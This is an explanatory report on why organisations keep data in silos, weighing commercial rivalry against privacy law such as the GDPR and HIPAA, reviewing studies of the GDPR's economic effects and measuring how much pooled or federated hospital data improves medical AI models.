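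Partners that do not compete have less to lose by sharing data. A bank's customers cannot move their current accounts to an online shop, and few patients choose between a hospital in Munich and one in Stockholm. Sharing may therefore move almost no business from one partner to the other, and the exposure of raw records may be the main commercial objection. This makes the 2019 argument more convincing for a bank and a retailer than for two banks, at least as far as rivalry is concerned.

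### American hospitals

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main American medical privacy law, allows hospitals and doctors to share patients' records for treatment without asking permission, though some state laws and the federal rules on addiction treatment are stricter. Hospitals also have a commercial reason to withhold records, because patients may hesitate to change hospitals if their records cannot follow them. This example shows what hospitals do when the main privacy law permits sharing, although sending one patient's file to another doctor is not the same as pooling millions to train a model.

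Miller and Tucker (2013), in *Health Information Exchange, System Size and Information Silos*, found that larger hospital groups were more likely to exchange records among their own hospitals but less likely to exchange them with outsiders. This pattern came from cases in which sharing might carry a commercial cost. The groups evidently had the technology to exchange records, so old computers are a less likely explanation for their failure to share with other hospitals.

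Other research suggests that larger organisations do not always share less. According to *Health Information Exchange Among US Hospitals*, only 10.7% of hospitals exchanged data with unaffiliated providers when a federal programme to promote electronic records was just beginning. Where exchange did take place, hospitals with a small market share were far less likely to take part than those with a large one. This does not strictly contradict the earlier result, because a group with many hospitals can have a small share of any one local market.

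The evidence on competition itself is more consistent. The same study found less exchange among for-profit hospitals and more in concentrated markets, where hospitals have fewer rivals. *The relationship between hospital and EHR vendor market dynamics* (an EHR is an electronic health record) concludes that competition between hospitals appeared to be the main obstacle to setting up regional exchange organisations. Competition between record software vendors may have kept hospitals from joining those that did exist. These findings are correlations, and competitive markets may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

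Congress responded to such behaviour in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which prohibits "information blocking". The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) wrote the detailed rules. Its *Enforcement Alert* describes information blocking as any practice likely to stop people from getting, sending or using electronic health records, or to make it seriously difficult. The rules took effect in April 2021 and apply to health-care providers, developers of certified record software and the networks that connect them. Exceptions let an organisation refuse a request for reasons such as protecting privacy, keeping its systems secure or preventing harm to a patient. But the organisation must meet the detailed conditions of the exception it relies on, so a general appeal to privacy is not enough.

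The survey figures below, from ONC's *Trends in Hospital Leaders' Perceptions of Information Blocking* (2026), show how often hospitals think that others block information.

| Hospitals that perceived possible blocking | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By anyone | 42% | 32% | 27% | 19% |
| By health-care providers | 36% | 12% | 9% | 13% |
| By developers of record software | 17% | 22% | 12% | 9% |
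| Providers refused to exchange patient information | 26% | 15% | 9% | 6% |
| Providers favoured certain partners or their own systems | 32% | 29% | 22% | 12% |

The last row comes closest to measuring a commercial motive. It covers providers that promote their own method of exchange, or that exchange records only with hospitals and doctors to whom they refer patients. In 2022 hospitals reported this practice more than twice as often as blocking by providers in general, although it is supposed to be one form of such blocking. Their answers evidently depended on how ONC asked the question, so the steep fall in the second row between 2021 and 2022 is somewhat doubtful. Hospitals' most common complaint about software developers concerned price.

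Organisations that run exchanges report more blocking than hospitals do. Olsen (2026), in *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking*, reports that more than 90% of exchanges had experienced a possible case in 2019 and 71% in 2025. An exchange deals with many hospitals and software companies, and it counts towards the 71% if even one of them is uncooperative. Both surveys record the opinions of those who wanted the data, who may not know whether a refusal fell under an exception.

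HIPAA's permission to share records for treatment did not change while perceived blocking fell, so HIPAA cannot have caused all of the earlier withholding. It is less clear how much of the fall the Cures Act caused, because national networks and software also changed over these years and neither survey has a comparison group of hospitals outside the rule.

Fear of punishment can explain only part of it, because enforcement came late. HHS OIG's *Information Blocking*, a page by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), puts the maximum penalty for software developers and networks at $1 million per violation. Providers face lower Medicare payments instead. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), the fines became available in September 2023 and the payment cuts in mid-2024, but HHS made enforcement a priority only in September 2025. In early 2026 regulators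 sent formal notices to developers of health record software whose products or practices seemed to break the rule. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, notes that developers found to have broken the rule could also lose the certification that some federal programmes require.

Even so, the government had not publicly penalised anyone by the summer of 2026, according to Parsons Behle & Latimer's *Information Blocking Enforcement Has Arrived*. ONC's complaints portal had received more than 2,500 submissions by 31 July. Of these, 1,938 were about providers, and 1,554 came from patients. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that HHS put off its proposed changes to the information-blocking rules in October.

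Many of these complaints may have nothing to do with competition. Reynolds (2026), in *10 ways your practice could be information blocking without knowing it*, writes that most medical practices do not hide records on purpose. They hold back laboratory results until a doctor has signed them, send every request to a fax machine or charge fees that nobody has reviewed for years. These habits resemble the "complicated administrative procedures" on the 2019 list of causes, and would continue even if privacy law were looser or competitors agreed to share data.

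### Machine data in Europe

The GDPR does not cover data about machines alone, such as the temperature of a wind turbine's gearbox. If the GDPR were the main reason for silos, companies should share this kind of data much more freely than personal data.

In its data strategy of February 2020, the European Commission wrote that sharing between companies had not taken off on a sufficient scale. It blamed weak economic incentives, including the fear of losing a competitive edge, and a lack of trust that partners would keep to their contracts. It also mentioned unequal bargaining power, the fear that others would misappropriate data, and uncertainty over who may use data that several companies helped to produce, but it did not list personal-data protection among the causes.

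A factory owner has good reason to worry about sharing a machine's readings, because they can reveal how much the factory produces and when its machines stand idle. A supplier could use this information in its next price negotiation. The machine's manufacturer may want to keep the same readings from independent repair firms, although the EU's Data Act now gives users of connected products a right to the data. Delgado Fernandez and colleagues write that manufacturers need clear agreements on intellectual property even for federated learning, where the readings stay in the factory. They also name protecting proprietary data as a central concern for research consortia.

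The size of the problem is uncertain. When the Commission proposed the Data Act in 2022, it said that companies never use 80% of industrial data. That doesn't mean companies are withholding it all, because much of it may be worthless, or the company that holds it may never have looked at it. The Commission was also arguing for a new law. Some machine data is also personal, such as a lorry's location log, which shows where its driver has been. Industrial data therefore shows that silos form without the GDPR, but not how many more the GDPR adds where it applies.

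### Privacy as a reason and as an excuse

When a company says it withholds data to protect customers' privacy, outsiders can seldom tell whether that is the real reason. Court cases and competition investigations provide some of the best evidence because both sides have to explain themselves.

One such case involves Epic Systems, a large American seller of hospital record software, and Particle Health, a start-up that helps organisations obtain and analyse medical records. Both sell tools that let health insurers request large numbers of records. In 2024 Epic complained to Carequality, a framework for exchanging records, that Particle let its customers mislabel their requests and hid who was making them. Labels matter because records can be requested for treatment without the patient's permission, while many other uses require it.

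Epic also stopped answering requests from 34 of Particle's customers. Particle sued in September 2024. In *Epic Antitrust Suit* (2024), Particle Health alleges that Epic cut off access "Based on Nothing But Pretext" to protect a monopoly. It says that Epic then demanded extra information from new Particle customers, some of whom waited more than a month for access instead of less than two days. Epic called the claims baseless. Healthcare Finance News' *Particle Health, Epic resolve dispute but antitrust lawsuit continues* reports that Epic said the real issue was Particle's breach of HIPAA's privacy rules.

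In September 2025 a federal judge dismissed five of Particle's nine claims but let three antitrust claims and a contract interference claim continue, according to Healthcare Dive. The judge wrote that Particle had described conduct "inconsistent with the rational behavior of a legitimate competitor". At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so this was not a finding against Epic. Epic said the court had also called Carequality's corrective plan for Particle "entirely reasonable", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Particle Health's antitrust lawsuit against Epic moves forward*.

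Particle's customers may have misused the exchange, and Epic may also have used the opportunity to harm a competitor. Three months after the ruling, Texas brought its own antitrust suit. The state alleges that Epic uses its control of patient records to stay dominant and prevents hospitals and patients from reaching important data (Bloomberg Law, *Texas Files Antitrust Suit Against Epic Systems Over Health Data*, 2025).

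European authorities have examined a similar charge against Apple. Since April 2021, its App Tracking Transparency system has required iPhone apps to ask users before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. This cut many advertisers off from data, while Apple also sells advertising. In March 2025, the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million for how it introduced the system. Other companies' apps often had to show a second request to meet European privacy law, so users had to agree twice to be tracked, although one refusal was enough to prevent it. Apple had not initially asked for similar consent in its own apps.

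Apple replied that the prompt gives people more control over their data, that the same rules apply to all developers, including Apple, and that privacy advocates and data-protection authorities support it. The French authority did not object to the system's aim, but found that Apple's way of pursuing it was neither necessary nor proportionate and hurt smaller publishers in particular. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority fined Apple a further €98.6 million, also because of the double request, and Apple said it would appeal.

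Both authorities asked whether a less restrictive safeguard would have worked. They did not have to decide whether Apple sincerely cared about privacy, because a company can have an honest concern and still choose the safeguard that harms its competitors most.

The French authority had used that approach earlier to open a silo. In 2014 it ordered GDF Suez to give competing gas suppliers access to part of the customer database it had built up as a monopoly. The authority first consulted France's data-protection regulator. Household customers then received notice and could object before GDF Suez passed on their details.

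## What changed in firms' use of data after the GDPR?

After May 2018, European firms stored less data than comparable American ones, and websites briefly sent data to fewer outside companies. Neither change shows that organisations stopped pooling data for AI. The bank in the earlier example could delete old payment records, and the retailer could drop an advertising partner, while the two continued to share data with each other. Either could also refuse to build a joint model while storing more data than ever, creating a silo that would not show up in any measure of storage. Economists have mostly studied storage and web partnerships, which they can trace through cloud bills and web traffic, rather than such refusals.

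### Less data in the cloud

The study covering the widest range of industries is *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, a working paper by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024, revised February 2026). It uses seven years of usage records from one of the largest cloud providers, companies that rent out storage and processing power over the internet. Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in a group unaffected by the law from the change in an affected group. The result is the law's effect, provided that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

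The affected group consisted of 16,281 firms that used data centres only in Europe, and the comparison group of 16,409 firms that used them only in the United States. The researchers allowed for differences in industry and in earlier cloud use. Storage in the two groups followed similar trends before the GDPR applied. Afterwards the European firms fell behind, by 12.9% in the first year and 25.7% in the second. Their processing fell behind by 7.8% and then 15.4%. (These figures are regression coefficients on logarithms. Converted exactly, the second-year gaps are about 23% for storage and 14% for processing.)

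The 25.7% gap in storage could have arisen without European firms deleting any data. If American firms had doubled their storage from 100 units to 200, for example, similar European firms would have grown from 100 to about 149.

The researchers doubt that firms merely deleted data they never used, because unused data needs no processing and processing fell too. They also checked whether firms had moved their data elsewhere, and found similar results for firms that used no other cloud provider and for start-ups, which seldom own servers.

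To turn these changes into a cost, they treated data D and computing C as two ingredients of a product they call information, I:

I = (ωC^ρ + αD^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ω and α are the weights of computing and data, and σ = 1/(1 − ρ) measures how easily a firm can replace one with the other. The paper's estimates of σ range from 0.32 to 0.44, so firms can hardly replace data with computing. The GDPR is modelled as a surcharge λ on data, which makes a firm behave as if data cost 1 + λ times its cloud price. This multiplies the ratio of computing to data by (1 + λ)^σ. With σ = 0.4, for example, a surcharge of 22.4% raises the ratio by about 8%.

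The researchers measured how the ratio had shifted in European firms, removed the part that cloud prices and American trends could explain, and calculated the surcharge that would account for the rest. This surcharge averaged 22.4%. The table gives the results by industry.

| | Software | Services | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage, second year | −25.3% | −18.0% | −40.4% |
| Processing, second year | −15.0% | −10.0% | −32.2% |
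| Cost of data | +28.1% | +20.3% | +15.3% |
| Cost of data and computing together | +5.3% | +3.3% | +2.5% |
| Share of data and computing in all costs | 11.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Total production costs | +0.62% | +0.16% | +0.08% |

The large surcharge has a small effect on total costs because firms spend much more on computing than on data, and much more on staff and equipment than on either. For a software firm, a 5.3% rise in the cost of an input that makes up 11.8% of its spending adds about 0.6% to total costs. Across all three industries, the increase still amounts to roughly €18 billion a year. The estimate leaves out fixed costs, such as a data-protection officer's salary, as well as lost innovation and the benefits of privacy.

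The surcharge is an estimate of how much more expensive holding data became relative to computing. It combines all the causes, including security, record-keeping, customers' requests and the risk of penalties. Manufacturers cut their storage most but have the lowest estimated surcharge, because they also cut their processing heavily.

If fear of regulators drove these changes, firms in countries with stricter authorities should have cut back more. The estimated storage gap is 6.3 percentage points larger in those countries, but the difference is not statistically significant, and the measure of strictness comes from a 2008 survey of firms' opinions.

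Demirer and colleagues could not see what the data was or what firms did with it. They left out firms with data centres on both continents, and their main sample ends in March 2020. Less sharing might explain part of the fall in storage, since every partner that receives a copy must store it. Firms may also have kept records for a shorter time, and researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations using cloud usage records.

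### Draghi and the 20% figure

In a September 2024 report on competitiveness for the European Commission, former European Central Bank president Mario Draghi argued that limits on storing and processing data create high compliance costs and make it harder to build large, integrated data sets for training AI. Silicon Continent, a newsletter on Europe's economy, cited the report's criticism of the GDPR in arguing that the law does more harm than good to European technology.

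Demirer and colleagues put the rise in the cost of data at 20% in the abstract of the February 2024 version of their cloud study, which was the current version when the report came out. Draghi used that number in a September 2025 speech, saying that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20% for European firms compared with American ones.

The study supports that statement, and the revised estimate is slightly higher. "The cost of data" here means the cost of holding data in the cloud, including the estimated burden of complying with the law, not the price of buying data from another company or of training a model. The study also found that total production costs rose by well under 1%, which is lost when the 20% is quoted alone.

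The study offers much less support for Draghi's argument about AI. It does not show whether firms merged their data sets or trained models on them, and its main sample ends more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. The small effect on total costs also does not prove that AI developers had little to lose. A company whose main input is personal data could face a much larger cost increase than the average software firm, and a project that never started because of legal doubt would not appear as a cost.

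### Visitors who opt out

A company can lose access to a partner's data if customers refuse consent, even when the partner is willing to share. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, studied a firm that many large travel websites allow to see what each visitor searches for. The firm predicts who is unlikely to buy and shows those people advertisements from competing sellers. It recognises returning visitors using cookies, small files stored in the browser. Once a website asked for consent as the GDPR requires, visitors could refuse these cookies and disappear from the firm's data.

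Researchers compared travel websites for five large European countries with those for the United States, Canada and Russia between April and July 2018. The number of cookies fell by about 12.5% and the number of recorded searches by 10.7%.

The visitors who remained were easier to follow. Before the GDPR, about 6% of cookies seen in one week turned up again four weeks later. That share then rose by half a percentage point, or roughly 8%, probably because some people had already been deleting cookies to protect their privacy. Someone who deleted her cookies between two visits looked like two people who each visited once. Under the GDPR she could refuse consent instead, which kept those one-visit cookies out of the firm's data.

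Advertisers' average bids rose by about 12%, probably because they could now tell more reliably which clicks led to a purchase. Clicks fell by 13.5%. Revenue seems to have fallen too, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The firm's predictions of who would buy did not become significantly worse.

This is one of the few studies that follow data from one organisation to another. It shows customers reducing the flow while the websites, as far as the researchers knew, continued to share the same data. However, the researchers could not have detected a website that ended the relationship, because they kept only websites with recorded searches in every week. The results also come from one firm over about three months, when many websites had not yet complied.

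Stricter consent can even help a company use data. Demirer and colleagues cite research by Godinho de Matos and Adjerid, which found that a large telecoms provider's marketing became better targeted under the GDPR.

### Websites that dropped their partners

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, observed companies ending relationships with outside vendors. Most websites use these vendors to sell advertising, host videos, count visitors or add social-media buttons. When someone opens a page, their browser contacts the vendors, so outsiders can see which ones a website uses. The browser often also sends the vendors an identifier that counts as personal data. The researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018 through a connection that made them look like a user in France.

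One week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer vendors. Three quarters of that drop came within two days of the deadline. By the end of the year the total was back at its old level, but advertising vendors, which had at first lost 24% of their connections, were still down 6%. The recovery may be less complete than it looks, because websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade and, without the law, might have had more in December than in May. The researchers had no clean comparison group to check this.

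Websites with a small share of European users cut more vendors than those with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, so a mostly American website risked a fine based on all its revenue for the sake of a few European visitors. The bank in the earlier example made a similar calculation when it turned down a probably lawful project. But regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, and the early lack of enforcement may help explain why websites added vendors again.

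Losing a vendor is different from refusing to pool data for a model. A connection shows that data can flow, but not how much flows or what the vendor does with it. Supporters of the GDPR could call the initial drop a success, since data minimisation is a central aim of the law. Johnson and colleagues also cite Zhuo and colleagues, who found no effect on the connections between the networks that make up the internet.

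### Why large companies may gain

Websites tended to keep the big vendors. Concentration in the vendor market rose by 17% in the week after the deadline, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. Neither needed new customers to do so. If a website uses Google and three small advertising firms and drops two of the small ones, Google's share of its connections rises from a quarter to a half. Overall concentration was back to normal by the end of 2018, but advertising remained 6.3% more concentrated than before.

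The legal scholars Michal Gal and Oshrit Aviv argue in *The Competitive Effects of the GDPR* (2020) that the law makes it relatively cheaper to use data inside one large firm than to share it between several small ones. Suppose one company owns both a bank and an online shop, while a smaller bank and a smaller shop are independent. The large company can ask for consent under a name that customers already know, find out how each of its departments collected its data, and spread its legal costs over millions of customers. The two small firms have to negotiate a contract, check that the other collected its data lawfully, and accept some risk of paying for the other's mistakes.

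If Gal and Aviv are right, the GDPR could strengthen silos between companies while doing little to limit the concentration of data within them. But purpose limitation still applies to large companies, and the Meta judgment and the Digital Markets Act place further limits on the largest platforms.

The results on websites fit the theory without proving it. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration did not depend on whether a website asked its visitors for consent, so websites probably drove it, rather than users who trusted well-known companies. But a website may keep Google because Google sells a better product or seems less likely to break the law. These studies did not track data moving between departments of a large company, which a full test of the theory would require.

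Other evidence also indicates that small firms had a harder time. The cloud study estimated a surcharge on data of 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) reports that small technology companies lost almost twice as much profit as the average firm, while large ones were relatively unaffected.

The pattern also appears in web traffic. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (2024) covers 6,387 websites and estimates that weekly visits fell by an average of 4.9% after three months and 10% after eighteen. The smallest sites were among those that lost the most, but nearly a quarter of all sites eventually gained visits. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of earlier research, cites a 12% fall in page views and online sales found by Goldberg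 and colleagues. Their figures come from website analytics software, so the fall may partly reflect visitors who refused to be counted.

### Apps, start-ups and research budgets

Some companies left the market. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%.

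The apps that left accounted for only about 3% of usage, so most people would hardly have missed them. The researchers worry more about the apps that developers never launched. Developers seldom know which app will succeed, so halving the number of launches may halve the number of future hits. Apps launched after the GDPR attracted about 45% less total usage, relative to the size of the market, than earlier generations had at the same age. From this the researchers estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

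Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected group to compare with. Among apps whose developers they could locate, 42% of those from the EU disappeared within a year, compared with 38% to 50% of those from six countries outside it. They argue that the GDPR affected apps everywhere, but something else could have caused the exits. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts or location, were nearly twice as likely to leave within one quarter, which supports the researchers' view. New launches also fell in Apple's store, so a change in Google's policies is an unlikely cause. But launches began to fall before the law applied, which the researchers interpret as developers preparing for it.

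They also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs. Almost all of those who sold data to third parties said their revenue had fallen. This reported fall is closer to evidence about data sharing than the number of apps is, although it concerns sales of users' data rather than joint projects.

Research on investment provides even less direct evidence about data sharing. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) compared data-dependent industries with others in Europe and the United States, before and after the GDPR. In Europe's data-dependent industries, funding rounds that included American investors but no EU ones fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups. American investors also became less likely to lead a round or to fund a company alone.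 European start-ups may therefore have lost experienced backers as well as money, but the figures do not show whether they had trouble getting data.

*Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments*, a study of large drug and biotechnology companies from 2013 to 2023, reports a much bigger effect. Four years after a stricter privacy law took effect, the companies it covered had cut research spending by about 39%. The estimate combines several countries' laws, so it does not measure the GDPR alone. The Covid-19 pandemic also changed drug companies' research budgets during this period. Compliance costs like those in the cloud study would hardly explain such a large drop, unless the companies also struggled to get access to patients' data.

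In *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025) used the announcement of the GDPR to study AI directly. They were interested in how strict privacy rules and national culture together affect the way inventors handle information. Their outcome is innovation, which could also change for reasons other than a lack of shared data.

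### Health research across borders

Health research provides the clearest cases of organisations that wanted to share data and could not. In April 2021 three networks of European academies published a joint report on the problem. One of them, ALLEA, announced the report in *International Sharing of Personal Health Data for Research* (2021), which describes researchers in public institutions who want to send pseudonymised health data outside the European Economic Area. The transfer usually depends on a contract unless the European Commission has issued an adequacy decision for the destination. Some foreign institutions cannot sign such a contract because their own country's law forbids it, and the academies found "no workable legal mechanism" for sharing the data with them.

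The commentary *Remove obstacles to sharing health data with researchers* lists US federal research institutions and the World Health Organization among those affected. US federal agencies, for example, generally cannot agree to let European courts decide disputes about their conduct. After the GDPR took effect, Finland's public health institute stopped sending data from a long-running diabetes study to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) because the NIH could not give the guarantees the institute thought it needed.

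Commercial rivalry explains little here, since the partners were public bodies that had chosen to work together. The GDPR and American law jointly caused the problem, because the GDPR required a promise that American law did not let the agency make. The academies represent researchers who want access to data, and their report does not measure how much research Europe lost. These cases also do not show that the GDPR stops two hospitals inside Europe from sharing scans.

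Science|Business' *Data protections rules ‘harming EU leadership’ in health research, says report* describes further delays at laboratories that "played it safe" and postponed projects because the rules were confusing and the penalties high. Rosa Castro of the Federation of European Academies of Medicine said that big universities could find lawyers but small ones might not have the resources. Gal and Aviv expected small companies to face the same disadvantage.

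Since then, the EU has made transfers to some American partners easier. In July 2023 the European Commission approved the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which lets European organisations send personal data to American ones that have joined and promised to follow its rules. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025. The United States had also introduced new limits on surveillance by its intelligence agencies, and these limits protect data sent under ordinary contracts too. A university that can sign such a contract therefore has less legal work to do than in 2021.

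The framework does not solve the problem at the NIH, because only organisations under the authority of the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Transportation can join. This excludes federal agencies and most non-profit universities. The European Commission's first adequacy decision for an international organisation, in July 2025, covered the European Patent Organisation, not the World Health Organization.

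## How much do data silos hold back AI?

Data silos greatly limit AI that depends on records held separately by hospitals, banks and other organisations, such as a model that finds rare tumours. They have almost no effect on chatbots, which learn mainly from other data. Even among specialised models, silos mainly hold back organisations with few records of their own.

### General-purpose models

Developers train large language models, the kind behind chatbots, mostly on public web pages, licensed books and articles, text written by other models, and material from their own users. As of late 2026, the best models can finish many software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They reached this level while hospitals and banks kept their records apart, so silos between organisations have not stopped their progress. Private records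 might still improve them at jobs the public web describes badly, such as assessing insurance claims.

The GDPR affects these developers more directly, because public text is full of personal data. In mid-2024 Meta announced that it would train AI on its European users' public posts, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). It relied on legitimate interest instead of consent, so users who did not want to take part had to object. In June 2024 it paused the plan at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main regulator in the EU. On 14 April 2025 it announced that it would resume the plan, and on 12 May a German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop it, according to a timeline by the law blog CR-online (2025).

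The court refused on 23 May. Meta had announced the plan a year earlier, and users had had time to object. The court also found no breach of the Digital Markets Act's rule against combining data without consent, because Meta was not joining up a particular person's data from different services, as it did in the linking that the Court of Justice restricted in 2023. Meta began training four days after the ruling, according to the legal commentary site Mondaq.

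Freshfields (2025), a law firm, found the decision convincing and consistent with the EDPB's opinion on AI models. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called it "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. One point of dispute is that the posts may include health details, other sensitive data and data about minors. The ruling came from an urgent procedure and does not bind other courts. A court in Schleswig later rejected a similar application. FAU's *Blogged* (2025) summarises an analysis of both cases by the legal scholar Paulina Jo Pesch, who reported unsettling details of the Cologne procedure. EU governments have since backed a change to the GDPR. The campaign group noyb, which also opposed Meta's plan, says in *AI* (2026) that the change creates "massive loopholes for AI".

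The dispute delayed this training by about a year. The effect of the missing posts on Meta's models is unknown, and the company could keep training them on other data in the meantime. The case also concerned Meta's use of posts it already held, not its access to another organisation's data.

### What hospitals gained by combining records

Models for rare diseases, card fraud, credit or drug discovery need facts that seldom appear on the web, such as which tumours came back and which borrowers defaulted. Each hospital or bank holds only some of these facts. Most published comparisons between models trained at one site and models trained across many come from hospitals.

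Many of these studies measure accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who later has the outcome than to one who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, 20 institutions on four continents trained a model called EXAM on 16,148 cases while keeping the records at each site. From a chest X-ray and 19 other items, such as age and blood results, EXAM predicted how much oxygen a patient would need 24 and 72 hours after reaching the emergency department. For the 24-hour prediction, models that each site trained alone had an average AUC of 0.795 on their own hospital's patients, but only 0.667 on patients from all the hospitals. EXAM scored 0.920 on both tests.

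The researchers also tested EXAM at three hospitals that had not helped train it. At the largest, it identified 95% of the patients who would die or need a ventilator within 24 hours, and wrongly flagged about 12% of the others. However, all three hospitals are in Massachusetts, and they share an ethics board with five of the hospitals that trained the model. They may therefore have resembled the training sites more than a randomly chosen hospital would.

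The largest such study of its time concerned glioblastoma, a brain cancer that affects about 3 people in 100,000. Pati, Baid and colleagues (*Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, 2022) trained a model to outline the tumour on brain scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. They measured the overlap between the model's outline A and an expert's outline B with the Dice coefficient, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), which is 1 when the two match exactly.

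The baseline, a public model trained on 231 cases from 16 sites, scored 0.66 on average. At six sites that took no part in training, the final model beat it by 15% on the actively growing part of the tumour, 27% on the part a surgeon would remove, and 16% on the whole affected area. These figures measure the benefit of adding thousands of patients to a small public collection, not what a hospital loses by working alone. In a closer test of that loss, the researchers had each of the four largest sites train its own model, then combined the four models. The final model was not significantly better than this combination, so the result only weakly supports their conclusion that even large sites gain from working together.

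Two studies from 2026 have clearer baselines. In *Exploring the limits of localization*, Cao, Balczewski and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict kidney injury after heart surgery, using 43,926 operations at 23 American hospitals. On later patients, models trained at one hospital had an AUC of 0.770, while a model trained on pooled records had an AUC of 0.856. The loss from silos was therefore about 0.086, a comparison the 2019 paper lacked. This may understate the loss, because the single-hospital figure leaves out hospitals with too few cases to train a model. Combining the hospitals' models without moving their records gave an AUC of 0.826, which recovered about two thirds of the loss. The pooled model also did well at four hospitals whose records were not used in training, with an AUC of 0.882.

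Theophanous, Lønne and colleagues (2026) studied anal cancer, which makes up about 0.3% of all cancers, in *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*. They trained a model on 1,428 patients from 14 centres and tested it at two others. Their measure, the c-index, is roughly the share of patient pairs that the model puts in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. For survival, the shared model scored 0.72 and a model from one centre with 210 patients scored 0.60. For spread to distant organs, the scores were 0.79 and 0.62. The study compared the shared model with only one centre's model, and another centre's might have scored higher or lower.

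### Why another hospital can help more than more patients

A model trained on one hospital's records may learn features specific to that hospital's patients, equipment and staff habits as well as general medical patterns. *Deep Learning-based Assessment of the Relation Between the Third Molar and Mandibular* (2026), a study of dental X-rays, found that models trained at one site did well there but failed at others. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* attributes similar failures on brain scans to differences in scanners and patients.

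Doctors may order more tests when they are worried, so a model can learn to treat frequent testing as a sign of danger. This would mislead it in a hospital that tests everyone on a fixed schedule. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) warns that a model may work for new patients but not when patients are measured in new ways.

Simple statistics explains why variety helps. Suppose a hospital wants to know how strongly a certain blood result predicts death, and estimates this from K other hospitals with n patients each. The true figure varies between hospitals with variance τ², and differences between individual patients add noise with variance σ². The expected squared error is

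E = τ²(1 + 1/K) + σ²/(Kn)

If the hospital instead uses records from m of its own patients, the error is σ²/m, because those records already reflect local conditions. The table uses invented values, τ² = 1 and σ² = 100.

| Data used for the estimate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| One other hospital, 1,000 patients | 2.1 |
| Ten other hospitals, 100 patients each | 1.2 |
| Twenty other hospitals, 100 patients each | 1.1 |
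| The hospital's own 50 patients | 2.0 |
| The hospital's own 1,000 patients | 0.1 |

Ten hospitals with 1,000 patients in total give a much better estimate than one. Going to twenty hospitals adds little, because outside data cannot remove a hospital's own difference from the average. A hospital with 50 patients should use the others' data, and one with 1,000 should rely on its own. Real models estimate thousands of such quantities and can mix local and outside data, so the best choice is seldom to use only one or the other.

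More varied data does not always help, either. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026), a study of images of human brain tissue, kept the number of samples fixed but varied the number of people they came from, from one to 18. Accuracy hardly changed, even though differences between people strongly affected how well the models worked on new people.

### Why the gains shrink

The hospital studies show the same shrinking gains. In the kidney study, about half of the improvement from 1 hospital to 23 came with the first four hospitals. In the glioblastoma study, an intermediate model trained on 2,471 patients from 35 sites was much better than the public model, but expanding to 71 sites and 6,314 patients brought no significant further gain on scans from unseen sites. By then the model already differed from the experts' outlines by no more than experts differ from each other, so it had little room to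 improve.

Large hospitals gain the least from collaboration. *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation* compares models that measure spine and pelvis angles on X-rays. The table gives the average error for one angle on each hospital's own patients.

| Hospital | Model trained there | Model trained on pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| BCN (many images) | 5.9° | 6.9° |
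| BOR (many images) | 6.5° | 6.6° |
| IST (few images) | 11.1° | 5.2° |
| MAD (few images) | 16.5° | 7.0° |

Pooling data roughly halved the error at the two small hospitals but made little difference at the two large ones. Errors varied a lot from one X-ray to the next, so the small differences at the large hospitals may be due to chance.

In one study of intensive care, pooling data from different health systems barely improved predictions. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) used 122,251 hospital stays from three American health systems to predict 12 events, including death and the need for a ventilator. The best model had an average AUC of 0.810 when each system trained it on its own data and 0.816 when they pooled the data.

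The size of the silos probably explains much of the difference from the kidney study, although the tasks also differ. Each intensive-care system had at least 15,000 patients to train on, whereas the hospitals in the kidney study averaged about 1,900 operations each. Burkhart and colleagues found that local models became competitive with shared ones after roughly 3,000 examples. The anal cancer centres had about 100 patients each, so none was likely to reach 3,000 for decades.

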